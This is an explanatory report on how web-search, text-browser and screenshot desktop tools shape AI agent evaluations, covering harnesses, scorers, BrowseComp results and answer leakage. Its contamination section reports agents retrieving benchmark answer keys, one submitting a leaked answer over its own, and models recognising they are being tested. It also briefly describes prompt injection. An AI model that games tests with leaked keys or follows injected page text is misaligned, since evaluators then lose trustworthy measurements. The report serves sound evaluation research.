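# Computer-use, browser and web-search tools in the evaluation of AI agents

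## The three kinds of tool and the loop they run in

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. On its own, a language model takes in text and images and produces text; it cannot open a web page or press a key. To test whether it can do computer work, evaluators set it tasks and connect it to tools that carry out its actions. The three main kinds are a web search tool, a browser that the model reads as text, and control of a whole desktop that the model sees through screenshots. Each shows the model different things and allows it different actions, so the same task can test quite different abilities depending on the tool.

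### One run, from prompt to score

*Inspect*, for example, is an open-source framework for testing AI models, first released in May 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, develops it with the company Meridian Labs. An *Inspect* evaluation has three parts: a dataset of tasks with target answers or grading guidance, a solver that produces an answer, and a scorer that grades it. The solver can be a single call to the model for a plain quiz, but it is a loop for an agent.

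The loop starts when the model receives the task and a text description of each available tool, including its purpose and the parameters it accepts. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "click at (412, 300)". The UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Basics* explains that the model only generates this request, and Inspect then runs the function and returns the result. Inspect is acting as the harness, the software that supplies the prompts and tools, runs the calls and returns the results. OpenAI's guide to computer use warns developers that the status "completed" on a call means the model has finished writing the call, not that the action has been carried out.

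The harness carries out the action in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine. Inspect gives every task its own sandbox so that one run cannot interfere with another. But according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*, only the work that a tool explicitly requests from the sandbox happens inside it. The search tool runs outside, so the agent can still search the web even if an evaluator cuts the container's internet connection.

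After the action, the model receives an observation, which shows the state of the screen or page as text, an image or both. The model then makes its next call. Because anyone can write a web page, an observation can also contain a prompt injection, which is text placed in a page, file or message that tries to give the agent instructions its user did not give. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Browser use tool* documentation that its Claude models sometimes follow such text even against the user's instructions.

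One turn of observing and acting is a step. A step can include several actions, and issuing them without looking at the screen in between is called batching. In Anthropic's example, the model clicks a search box, types a query and presses Enter, all in one turn. The harness performs the three actions in order. If the click fails, it skips the other two and reports them as not executed, since the model planned them assuming the click would work. Because a batch counts as one step, an agent that batches can take many more actions within a 50-step limit than one that acts once per step.

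Some harnesses end the loop as soon as the model produces a turn without a tool call. But models sometimes announce a call and then fail to make it, and these harnesses would grade the unfinished work as final. The UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* describes how Inspect's standard agent avoids this with a special submit() tool. If the model stops calling tools without submitting, the harness prompts it to continue or submit. The agent gets one submission by default, but the evaluator can allow more, in which case the harness tells the agent that its answer was wrong and the agent tries again. A run also ends when the conversation fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), unless the evaluator has set the harness to shorten the history. Evaluators can also cap messages, tokens, time or cost.

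These rules differ a lot between evaluations. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an agent with five tools on a Linux machine, looking for a "flag", a hidden string that proves it has solved a hacking exercise. The agent could submit any number of flags, and the attempt ended when it submitted the correct one, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. A success rate measured this way is weak evidence of how the same agent would do with a single submission.

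A run's trajectory is the full record of its observations and actions. A scorer, which may be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the run succeeded. For a set of tasks, evaluators report either binary completion or a partial score. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement, and a partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that it met. An agent that meets 90% of the checkpoints in every task has a partial score of 90% and a binary completion of 0%.

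### Search, browser and desktop

| Tool | What the model receives | What it can do | What kind of task needs it | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Extracts or a summary of matching pages, as text | Write queries, read results, search again | Finding public information | Operating anything: pressing a button, filling in a form, logging in |
| Text-reading browser | The page's text and a list of its controls, each with a label the model can use | Open addresses, click, type, fill in forms, switch tabs | Work that stays inside web pages | Use of other programs; finding a control by its appearance |
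| Desktop control | Screenshots | Click, drag and scroll at pixel positions; press keys | Work across several programs, or in one that offers no usable text description | Planning on its own, since a missed click can sink a good plan |

The companies' own advice makes the same distinctions. OpenAI recommends web search for public information that needs no interaction. Anthropic recommends its browser tool when the task involves acting on web pages, or when pages build their content with JavaScript. It recommends its desktop tool when the task needs the whole machine. The browser in these set-ups is often a headless browser, a real browser that a program runs without a visible window.

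Desktop control is the most general of the three because almost all software for ordinary users has a graphical interface, with windows, buttons and menus worked by mouse and keyboard. Evaluators can also give the agent code tools (a command line, scripts, file editing or programming interfaces) to use instead of the mouse and keyboard. With a command line, for example, an agent can rename a thousand files without opening a folder window.

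Text-based tools came first. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching, following links and quoting passages in a text-only browser. In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use as a public test, which let a Claude model work a desktop from screenshots. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that worked a browser from screenshots. By 2026 both companies were offering packaged toolsets for the browser and the desktop, and the kinds of tool had begun to overlap. Anthropic's browser toolset, whose version name carries the date 1 August 2026, gives the model 27 tools by default and lets it switch between page text and screenshots. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI now recommends that the model write short scripts that move the mouse or drive the browser, but it keeps the older set of ready-made clicks and keystrokes as an alternative.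 An earlier reference page for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.tool*, lists web_search(), web_browser() and computer(), one for each row of the table. The institute's *Changelog* (2026) records that the developers deprecated web_browser() on 28 September 2026 and announced its removal. Evaluators who want a text-reading browser in Inspect can still connect an external one.

### One page, seen three ways

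OpenAI's guide includes a small practice page that shows the differences well. The page has the heading "Parcel pickup", the line "Order #1042 is ready." and a control labelled "Show pickup details". Clicking the control reveals a line with the locker number, 18, and a pickup code, 6249, both of which the agent has to report.

Suppose first that the agent has only web search, and that the page is on the public web. (OpenAI's version exists only inside a local browser, and a real parcel page would probably require a login.) The model sends a query and gets back a title and a snippet, such as "Parcel pickup: Order #1042 is ready." It can rephrase the query, but it can't press the button. It could still get the right answer without operating the page, because the folded line is always in the page's source code, and a search engine that indexed the source might print it in the snippet.

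A text-reading browser usually works from the accessibility tree, the structured text description of an interface that browsers make for screen readers. It lists the roles, names, states and values of the elements on the page and how they nest, as Cloudflare's *New Browser Run endpoint for accessibility trees* (2026) puts it, and leaves out the clutter of the raw code. In the notation of Anthropic's tool, with the state added, the parcel page would look roughly like this:

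```
heading "Parcel pickup" [ref_1]
paragraph "Order #1042 is ready." [ref_2]
button "Show pickup details" (collapsed) [ref_3]
```

The tags in square brackets are element references, which let the model act on an element without giving its position. The model has to work out that the third line is the one that matters and send a click on ref_3. The harness records which element each reference stands for and performs the click. When the model reads the page again, a new line shows the locker and the code. The task tests reading and choosing, so the button's position, size and colour make no difference.

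With desktop control, the model receives a screenshot, 1024 pixels wide and 768 high in OpenAI's example, but no list of controls. It must read the words in the image, recognise that the small triangle and the label beside it together are clickable, and give a position measured from the top left corner, such as (90, 123). Turning an intention such as "press Save" into the right place on the screen is called grounding. If the model clicked 30 pixels too low, it would hit a blank part of the page, and it would have to notice that the next screenshot was unchanged and try again. After a successful click, it still has to read "6249" correctly from the pixels.

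OpenAI's sample code permits only screenshots and left clicks inside the control's rectangle, blocks the page's network requests, and allows at most six requests to the model. At the end it checks the page and reports a failure if the details are still collapsed, regardless of the model's answer.

That last check works as a scorer, but it tests only whether the model opened the pickup details. It prints the true details next to the model's answer without comparing the two, so a model that opened the details and then misread the code as 6248 would pass. Inspect's includes() scorer, which looks for the target text in the submitted answer, would fail the same run. An agent that used code tools to pull the correct pickup code from the page source, without opening the details, would pass includes() but fail the check. Either scorer can be appropriate, depending on whether the evaluator wants to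 know if the agent operated the page or if it found the information. A task description as short as "get the pickup code for order 1042" does not specify which.

### What a score belongs to

A score depends on the model, tool, harness, environment (the machine or website on which the agent acts) and scorer. An evaluator can get a different score from the same model by changing any of the other four, though scores are often published with only the model's name.

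This can easily happen unintentionally in Inspect, which can give different models different tools under the same name. Unless the evaluator specifies an outside search provider, web_search() uses the search service built into the model under test, so comparing an OpenAI model with a Claude model partly compares the two companies' search services. The computer() tool, which provides an Ubuntu desktop with Firefox and a few other programs, similarly adapts to the desktop tool that each company defines for its models. Even the same model can get different desktop tools depending on how the evaluator reaches it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Tools*, Claude Opus 5.5 receives Anthropic's August 2026 desktop toolset through Anthropic's own service or Google's Vertex, but an earlier desktop tool through Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Foundry.

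Adapting the tool to the model can be reasonable. A company may have trained its model on its own tool's format, so a test that used a common format would partly measure how well each model copes with an unfamiliar one. An evaluator who wants to know the best a model can do should probably let it use its native tools. An evaluator who wants to compare how well two models search, given the same results to work with, should use the same search provider for both. A published table is hard to interpret if it doesn't make clear which of these the evaluator did.

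The harness also changes over time. In Inspect, a click call that gave no position failed until 28 September 2026, and since then it has clicked at the pointer's current position. Until 25 October, a click aimed outside the screen landed at the screen's edge, but the harness now rejects it. Scorers changed in the same weeks. One used to mark a correct multiple-choice letter wrong if the model had put it in bold or brackets. Another, which measures word overlap between answer and target, began to count repeated words. The UK AI Security Institute notes in its changelog that scores can rise or fall as a result. It gives no figures for how far any benchmark moved, and many tasks may be unaffected. Still, anyone comparing an agent's scores from August and November needs to know the harness version as well as the model.

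## Web search tools and what they measure

Web search is probably the easiest of the three tools to connect to a model, but its scores are hard to interpret. A good search engine, facts the model learned in training and answers that have leaked onto the web can all raise the score, even if the agent is not especially good at searching.

### From query to answer

To search the web, the model writes a query, such as "comic character breaks fourth wall raised by monks". The harness sends the query to a search provider, which keeps an index of web pages. The provider ranks the matching pages and returns the top few, usually as titles, addresses and short extracts called snippets. Some providers return a written summary instead. The model then searches again, opens a page or answers.

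*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides web search into "search", which returns ranked addresses with snippets, and "visit", which opens a chosen page and extracts or summarises the relevant part. Some tests offer only "search", so the agent can miss facts further down a page that the snippet doesn't include. In the harness used for *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a search benchmark discussed below, the agent gets up to ten results per search and must give an address and specify what to look for when it opens a page.

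At the end, the model writes its answer. The evaluator can also tell it to cite the pages it relied on, which makes the answer easier for a person to check. Most of the scores in this section depend only on whether the answer matches a reference answer, so citations don't affect them.

### Built-in and external providers

According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect supports six built-in search providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and Perplexity), each working only with its own company's models. It also supports three external providers that work with any model: Tavily, Exa and Google's Programmable Search Engine.

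Even when an evaluator names an external search provider, the models may not all use it. If the list of providers reads "openai, tavily", Inspect gives OpenAI's models OpenAI's search and every other model Tavily, so the evaluator is still partly comparing search services with different indexes and ranking rules.

Using one external provider for every model removes most of this difference, but not always all of it. With Inspect's Exa option, a language model from Exa's range writes an answer from the pages, so some of the reading and combining happens before the tested model sees anything. With Google's search engine, a model first judges which results are relevant. By default this is the model under test, so a stronger model also gets better-filtered results unless the evaluator names one fixed model for the filtering.

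Filters and limits also change the task. Tavily's options include a maximum number of results, a time range, and lists of domains to include or exclude. A short list of permitted domains makes a question much easier if the answer is on one of them and nearly impossible if it isn't. With a limit of five results, success depends more on the provider's ranking and the wording of the query, because the model doesn't receive any lower-ranked results. Evaluators exclude domains mainly to keep the model from finding leaked answers. Inspect documents no domain lists among the options for Exa or Google's search engine, so evaluators who need them have fewer providers to choose from.

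### BrowseComp

OpenAI published BrowseComp in 2025. It has 1,266 questions on topics such as entertainment, science, history and politics. The question writers started from a known answer and built a question out of obscure clues that lead to it. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* page reproduces one of OpenAI's published examples, which asks for a fictional character who sometimes breaks the fourth wall, received help from selfless ascetics, is known for his humour, and had a television show between the 1960s and the 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man, which is easy to check with a few look-ups but hard to find from the clues, because very many characters talk to the audience.

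According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the writers also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve the questions. This screening made the benchmark hard, but it also partly explains why those models' first scores were low.

People find the questions hard too. Annotators recruited for *LiveBrowseComp* solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. They used only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

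The models passed that figure early. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a page that collects published results, lists 2025 scores of 49.7% for OpenAI's o3, 51.5% for Deep Research and 54.9% for GPT-5. By September 2026, the table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 1,266 questions, the sampling error on a score of 91% is about ±1.6 percentage points, so these differences are too small to rank the three models.

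They are also small compared with the effect of the set-up. A Steel.dev leaderboard records how each company ran the test. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 90.4% to 92.2% when four copies worked in parallel, and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 88.0% to 93.3% in a multi-agent configuration. The Qwen3.5 model scored 78.6% when the harness discarded the old history and 69.0% when the harness condensed it. This gap of nearly ten points comes from how the harness handled a full context window, which has little to do with how well a model writes queries.

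### How much the search engine contributes

OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models and search services, ran BrowseComp with the model held fixed and the search configuration varied. The agents saw only extracts from the results and could not open full pages. With up to 25 steps, Claude Opus 5 answered 89.0% of questions correctly using Perplexity's search engine, 86.3% using Parallel's and 82.2% using Exa's. The number of steps made a much larger difference, as these results with Perplexity's engine show:

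| Steps allowed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | 46.3% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| 25 | 89.0% | 82.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is well ahead with one step but well behind with 25, so an evaluator who tested at only one budget could name either model as the better searcher, depending on the budget. In the same data, the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 77.0% with Perplexity's engine, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own search (77.8%). These two runs covered only about 100 questions each, and the larger runs in the table also varied in size, so gaps of a few points may not mean much. The effect of the budget is far too large to be explained by these differences in the number of questions.

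A live search engine also changes from week to week, which makes any such comparison hard to repeat. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of documents. The researchers gave o3 each BrowseComp question and its answer, and told it to find pages that supported every clue. They dropped the questions for which o3 failed or a page would not download. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the rest, which left 830 questions. To make the search difficult, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran those through Google and added the results as distractors. The final collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 documents with needed evidence and 76 distractors.

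The evaluator can now change the retriever, the program that ranks the documents, and keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, an older method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that compares texts by meaning. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25 and 70.1% with the neural retriever, and it made slightly fewer searches with the latter. Claude Opus 4's score more than doubled, from 15.5% to 36.1%, but was still lower than GPT-5's score with BM25. The choice of search engine mattered less for Claude Opus 5 in OpenRouter's live tests, perhaps because commercial engines differ less in quality than these two retrievers.

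The fixed collection has drawbacks. The 830 questions are the ones whose evidence o3 or a student could find and download, so they may be easier than the other 436. The collection is also far smaller than the web. When Chen and colleagues enlarged it to nearly ten million documents, the ranking of the retrievers stayed the same, but they tested this with only two weak agents, neither of which scored much above 10% to begin with.

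### The abilities behind one score

In a search task, an agent has to write queries, keep trying when they fail, judge sources, combine facts from different pages and know when to stop. A BrowseComp score doesn't separate these abilities, because a bad query and stopping too early both lead to a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues used a fixed set of documents, which let them measure some of these abilities individually.

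An agent has to pick out a clue from the question to search for, because searching for the whole question returns mostly distractors. With that query, the top five results contained only 1.2% of the evidence documents using BM25 and 14.5% using the neural retriever.

Searching more also improves accuracy, although its effect is hard to separate from that of reasoning. The small open model gpt-oss-20B made about two searches per question at its low reasoning setting and about 24 at its high setting, where its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. The gain comes from both the extra searches and the extra time to think that the high setting allows.

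Most of GPT-4.1's failures came from not finding the evidence, and far fewer came from combining facts. It scored 35.4% when it had to search with the better retriever, but 93.5% when the researchers gave it all the relevant documents. The standard tool returned only the first 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) of each search result. When GPT-4.1 could also open full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

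Citations give a rough measure of how well an agent judges sources. With the neural retriever, 83% of the documents that GPT-5 cited were ones the annotators had marked as evidence, compared with 20% for the open model Qwen3-32B. The agents also had to state their confidence, which differed from their accuracy by 55 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 9 for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 9 searches on average, and GPT-5 after about 22. Poor calibration may explain part of the difference in searches, because an agent that is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to search again.

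### Searching or remembering

Even a fixed collection can't show whether the agent needed to search. *LiveBrowseComp* tested models on BrowseComp without any tools, giving them four attempts at each question. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right at least once from memory alone, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 20.4%. With search, they reached similar scores of 73.0% and 69.8%, so search added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5 and 49.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

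In the trajectories of every model tested, more than half of the queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. The agents seem to guess an answer and then look for confirmation. When they retrieved a document that supported the right answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

In a further experiment, the researchers left the search tool working but removed every document that supported the answer. The average score fell to 6.2%, below the 26.1% the same models scored with no tools. The researchers conclude that the agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses and are misled when they find no confirmation. That is plausible for some runs, but an agent that declines to answer without support would also score zero, so the result doesn't show that all the agents were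 misled.

*LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the researchers built it. No model scored above 2% without tools. With search, all eleven models did worse than on BrowseComp, by 14 to 36 points. GPT-5.4 fell from 72.1% to 43.2%. The ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 led DeepSeek v3.2 by 16.6 points on BrowseComp but trailed it by 3.7 on the new questions. Human annotators solved 31% of the new questions, almost the same share as on BrowseComp, so memory is a more likely explanation for most of the drop than harder questions.

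### When the search finds the answer key

It is a worse problem when a search returns the benchmark's own answers than when a model answers from memory, since the memory is at least part of the model. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) call this search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. Unlike ordinary data contamination, in which a model has seen the test during training, it can affect a model trained long before anyone wrote the questions.

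Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI ran three Perplexity search agents on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. For about 3.4% of these questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the exam, with answers, from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one run, the agent compared its own wrong answer with the answer in the copy and submitted the copy's answer.

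Questions with leaked answers might have been easier anyway, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. This changes the score on the whole exam by at most half a percentage point, which matters only when models are nearly tied. But the check identified leaks only by web address and only on one site, so 3.4% is a minimum. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools could not read its dataset previews.

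Wang and colleagues also checked the content of the pages for leaks, using six sets of medical questions. The leakage was much worse here, as medical exam questions circulate widely on revision sites and forums. An open agent called Tongyi Deep Research retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in the MedMCQA set. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from another set, MedQA. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, but this estimate is less reliable than the blocking experiment because it assumes that the questions with and without leaks were equally difficult. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same problem in benchmarks built from past software bugs, where an agent with internet access can look up how the developers fixed the real bug.

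BrowseComp also has leaks. Anthropic revised its published scores for two models after an improved check of the runs found "unintended solutions" that the first check had missed. The check found three more for Claude Opus 4.6, whose single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%, and nine more for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%.

Both revisions link to an Anthropic post about "eval awareness", which describes a Claude model that recognised it was being tested on BrowseComp. The questions are probably not hard to recognise, since few real users would describe a cartoon character by his connection to ascetics and the number of episodes in his show. An agent that recognises the benchmark can look for the answer key instead of researching the question. OpenAI encrypts the dataset it distributes, mainly to keep it out of training data, but Han and colleagues warned in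 2025 that more capable agents might get past simple encryption.

It is hard to tell from search results alone whether an agent has recognised a test. Wang and colleagues treat results from dataset hosts or exam sites as a sign that the agent is seeking the benchmark, but a search engine can return such pages for a query that wasn't seeking it. On MedQA, the Tongyi agent did worse on the questions where these results appeared (88.0%) than on the rest (92.8%), so most of them probably didn't help it.

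### Which remedies work

Blocklists are the easiest defence, and they stop known leaks. For each model, Anthropic re-ran 11 flagged questions from the multi-agent test after adding the leaking pages to its blocklist. Claude Opus 4.6 still got 8 of the 11 right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 5. Re-running flagged questions is fairer than marking every flagged answer wrong, because the agent could often have found the answer without the leak.

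A blocklist can't cover pages that nobody has noticed yet. Han and colleagues found that third parties had uploaded fresh copies of benchmarks whose official versions required an access request. Some had removed the canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the dataset and keep it out of training data. Han and colleagues also tried limiting the search to pages older than the benchmark. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam fell, which suggests that later pages had been helping. But the filter relied on dates, which some pages lack, and it could also have removed useful, legitimate later pages.

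A fixed collection like BrowseComp-Plus gives evaluators much firmer control over leaks, because the agent can only find leaks that are in the collection, and the evaluator can check for them in advance. However, it doesn't stop models from answering from memory. Models in the *LiveBrowseComp* study could answer between 20% and 44% of its questions without any tools.

Private questions deal with both problems for a while, since neither the web nor the training data should contain the answers as long as the questions stay private. Using a live search engine partly exposes them, because the agent's queries send pieces of each question to the provider, and those pieces become public if anyone later publishes the search logs. The fresh questions in *LiveBrowseComp* are available on Hugging Face, so their advantage will also fade as new models learn the facts and copies spread, unless someone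 keeps writing new ones.

Reading the logs is useful alongside all of these, because it can reveal leaks that the evaluator did not expect, but it can also miss some. When Wang and colleagues used a language model to look for leaked answers, it caught 83% of the cases that human annotators had found in one dataset, and Anthropic's first check also missed some. The evaluator also needs logs that show every query and every page. Wang and colleagues chose the Tongyi agent for their main experiments partly because it provides such logs. Han and colleagues chose Perplexity's agents because Perplexity's service offered the most search filters. An evaluator who lets each model use its own company's search may have neither complete logs nor these filters.

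## Browser tools that read the page as text

A search tool can find the right page, but it can't fill in the form on it. For that, an agent needs a browser.

### From a web address to a list of elements

When a headless browser opens a page, it downloads the page's HTML (the code that describes its content) and builds a tree of elements called the document object model (DOM). Then it runs the page's scripts, which can fetch more data and add, change or remove elements. On many sites, the scripts produce nearly all of the visible content, so a program that only downloaded the HTML would get an almost empty page. The browser also works out the layout, so it can still take a screenshot if the harness requests one.

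The harness has to decide when the page is ready to read. Selenium, a long-established library for controlling browsers, waits for the browser's "load" event after navigating to a page, but scripts can add content after that. *Browser agent tools*, documentation for the open-source agent OpenClaw, warns that a slow tab may still be loading when the agent receives it, so the agent may have to wait or read the page again. An agent that reads a results page a second too early will see no results and may report that there are none. The evaluation would then record a model failure that a longer wait in the harness might have prevented.

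The browser derives the accessibility tree, which contains elements' roles, names and states, from the DOM. An element's name often comes from its visible text, a form field's label, or the page author's description of an image. Browsers don't always build this tree. According to *Accessibility Inspect Tools*, from the documentation for Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, a tester on Windows can turn the tree on by starting a screen reader or launching the browser with a special flag, and can then print it as text. An agent's harness similarly writes the tree as text, with one line for each element and an element reference on each line.

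### A search, step by step

Suppose an agent has to find out on which floor a university library keeps a book called *Mineral Atlas*. With Anthropic's August 2026 browser toolset, the run could go like this:

1. The model calls `navigate` with the library's address. The harness loads the page and returns a short confirmation with the tab's title and address.
2. The model calls `read_page` and asks for interactive elements only. It receives this list:

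```
link "Opening hours" [ref_1]
link "My account" [ref_2]
textbox "Search the catalogue" [ref_3]
button "Search" [ref_4]
```

3. The model clicks ref_3, types "mineral atlas" and presses Enter, all in one batch.
4. The browser loads a results page, and the harness reports the tab's new address. The four old references stop working, because the page they belonged to has gone.
5. The model calls `read_page` again, this time without the filter:

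```
heading "1 result" [ref_5]
link "Mineral Atlas" [ref_6]
text "Floor 3, shelf G12" [ref_7]
```

The model can now answer only because it chose to turn the filter off for the last step. With the filter on, it would have received the link but not the floor number, which is plain text rather than a control. It would then have had to read the page again, open the book's own page or guess.

### How much of the page the model receives

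Anthropic's toolset has 31 commands, 27 of which are on by default. The main command for reading a page is `read_page`, which returns every visible element by default. The "interactive" filter keeps only the visible controls, and the "all" filter adds elements that are off screen. The model can also limit how many levels of nesting the harness follows (15 by default), or pass a reference to read only one element's contents, such as a single table. On long pages, it can also use `find`, which returns up to 20 elements that match a plain-language description, and `get_page_text`, which returns plain text and gives priority to the main article.

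The harness should cut the output of `read_page` at 50,000 characters, very roughly 12,000 tokens, and say so in the text so that the model can ask for a smaller part of the page. But the developer of each harness writes this code, and Anthropic neither runs it nor enforces the limits. Two evaluators who report using Anthropic's browser tool may therefore have given the same model different page text. One could have built `find` on simple word matching and the other on a second language model, which would do part of the agent's work.

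References also depend on the harness. A reference is valid only in the tab that produced it, and only until the tab moves to another page or the current page changes substantially. If the model uses an expired reference, the harness should return an error with an instruction to read the page again, which takes an extra step but does no harm. Renumbering the elements while the model is still using the old list is more dangerous, because ref_3 might now mean "Delete" instead of "Search". Anthropic tells developers not to do this. If it happened in an evaluation, the wrong click would probably be counted against the model, and the cause might not be clear from the trajectory alone.

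Most click commands accept either a reference or a coordinate. Anthropic recommends references wherever the tree is usable, because they still work when a banner loads late and pushes the button further down. Some commands accept only one of the two. For example, setting a form field directly requires a reference, while dragging requires coordinates. Playwright is a library for controlling browsers that also offers ready-made agent tools. According to its *Interaction* documentation, every interaction tool takes a reference, including the one for dragging. An agent moving a card between two columns of a planning board therefore has to find the coordinates on the screen with Anthropic's toolset, but can work from the page's text with Playwright's.

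Anthropic's default commands also include `screenshot` and `zoom`, so a score with this toolset doesn't necessarily measure text reading. The toolset also lets the harness attach images to other results. An evaluator who wants to measure text reading alone has to switch off both commands and keep the harness from attaching images.

Anthropic estimates that the text of a typical page often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot, which is a reason to prefer text. However, the descriptions of the 27 default commands add about 6,600 tokens to each request. Every page the model reads also stays in its history unless the harness removes it, so a long run through large pages can fill the context window.

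### OpenAI's BrowserToolset

OpenAI's BrowserToolset leaves more of the design to the developer, who writes a driver (the code that reads the page and carries out actions) and chooses which operations the model may use. The model receives these operations as ordinary function tools.

OpenAI's demonstration uses a small form for creating a visitor badge, on which the model can only read, type and click. Reading returns the page's text and a separate list of two elements, each with a reference ("name" or "save"), a role and a label. The developer wrote this list by hand, so the driver doesn't use an accessibility tree. A confirmation function approves only typing "Mira" into the name field and clicking the button. At the end, the script checks that the page shows "Badge ready: Mira".

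These precautions make sense in a demonstration, where the developer knows what should happen. As a test of an agent, the form would measure very little, because the model chooses between two elements and the harness rejects every wrong entry. Real drivers can also differ in how much they simplify a task, though less extremely. A driver that lists only the 12 relevant controls makes the task much easier than one that lists all 300 on the page. A BrowserToolset score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the driver.

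The open-source agent platform OpenHands built its own BrowserToolSet on a framework called browser-use. Despite what the name may suggest, the toolset is unrelated to OpenAI's tool.

### What happened to Inspect's browser

The UK AI Security Institute's reference page of June 2026 describes a switch called `interactive` in `web_browser()`, the headless browser that Inspect's developers have since deprecated. The switch was on by default and let the agent click, type and submit forms. An evaluator could turn it off to test only how well an agent found and read pages.

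According to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, 12 days before deprecating the tool, the developers changed where its browsers were installed so that it would work without administrator rights. A call to `web_browser()` now logs a warning. The changelog records no removal up to 31 October, but in November the institute's list of standard tools no longer included a browser. The developers gave no reason for the deprecation in the changelog, but ready-made browser tools from other developers may have made the tool unnecessary.

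Evaluators can connect one of those tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to models, and choose which of its commands the agent gets. Since 6 October, however, Inspect has blocked remote MCP servers while an approval policy (a set of rules about which tool calls need permission) is active, because the model's provider would otherwise run the calls without approval. Evaluations that rely on `web_browser()` will eventually need a replacement for it. Their new scores may not be comparable with the old ones, since a different browser tool will probably present the same page differently.

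### Where the text fails

Some pages draw content instead of building it from elements. An airline might draw its seat map on a canvas, an area that scripts paint pixel by pixel. The accessibility tree may then contain one element for the whole map and none for the seats. Embedded videos and remote desktops cause the same problem. In these cases, Anthropic recommends taking a screenshot and clicking by coordinate.

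Frames embedded from other sites are also difficult to read as text. An online shop may show its card form in a frame that belongs to a payment company. Browsers keep such frames separate for security, and the tree that the harness reads often has no useful entry for the fields inside. An agent with only text could fill in the delivery address and then find nowhere to enter the card number.

An agent that reads a page only once can get a plausible but wrong count of a long list. A mail program with 2,000 messages may create only the 30 rows on the screen and replace them as the user scrolls. The "all" filter doesn't help, because the other rows don't exist in the page yet. To count the unread messages, the agent has to scroll, read and keep a running total.

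A button that shows only a picture of a bin may have no name in the tree, so the model receives something like `button [ref_9]`. The model then has to guess what the button does from the neighbouring lines or click it to find out, and clicking is risky if the button deletes something. An agent's score therefore depends partly on how carefully the site's developers labelled their controls.

The websites that researchers use to test agents have such faults too. For *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), experienced accessibility testers examined four self-hosted applications from WebArena, a widely used collection of test websites. The study uses 121 of the faults they confirmed, and 51 of these concern links, such as those whose purpose isn't clear from their text and surroundings. The researchers selected the faults to build a benchmark, so these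 numbers don't show how common each type is.

Finally, the tree leaves out much of what a page conveys visually. If an accounts page marks overdue invoices only in red, the model receives the same text for an overdue invoice as for a paid one. A chart may appear as an image with a short description, or with none. An agent that can also take screenshots may get past all of these obstacles, but its score then also depends on how well it sees the page and aims its clicks.

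### What a text browser tests

A text-reading browser mainly tests whether an agent can find the right control among many, operate the controls in a sensible order, and keep track of what has changed. The harness can make changes easier to track. For example, when a link opens a new tab that the model didn't request, a harness that follows Anthropic's instructions returns an updated list of tabs with the result of the click. Without that list, the model might keep reading the old tab and treat the click as failed.

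With the tool, the agent doesn't have to find controls by sight or aim a pointer at them, and it can also need fewer steps. To choose Norway from a list of countries, a mouse user has to open the list, scroll and click, while an agent with Anthropic's toolset can set the field to "Norway" with one command. References also let the agent use controls that are hard to hit with a pointer. A high score with the tool is therefore weak evidence that the agent could do the same job from the screen alone.

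Finding the right element can be hard even when the agent doesn't have to aim its clicks. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested this with browser-use, an open-source framework that provides the agent's loop, observations and actions. Such a framework lets researchers change the model while keeping the tools the same. Browser agents in general can receive screenshots, text versions of the DOM or the accessibility tree, the browser's state and a history of their own actions. They can click, type, navigate, scroll and inspect elements.

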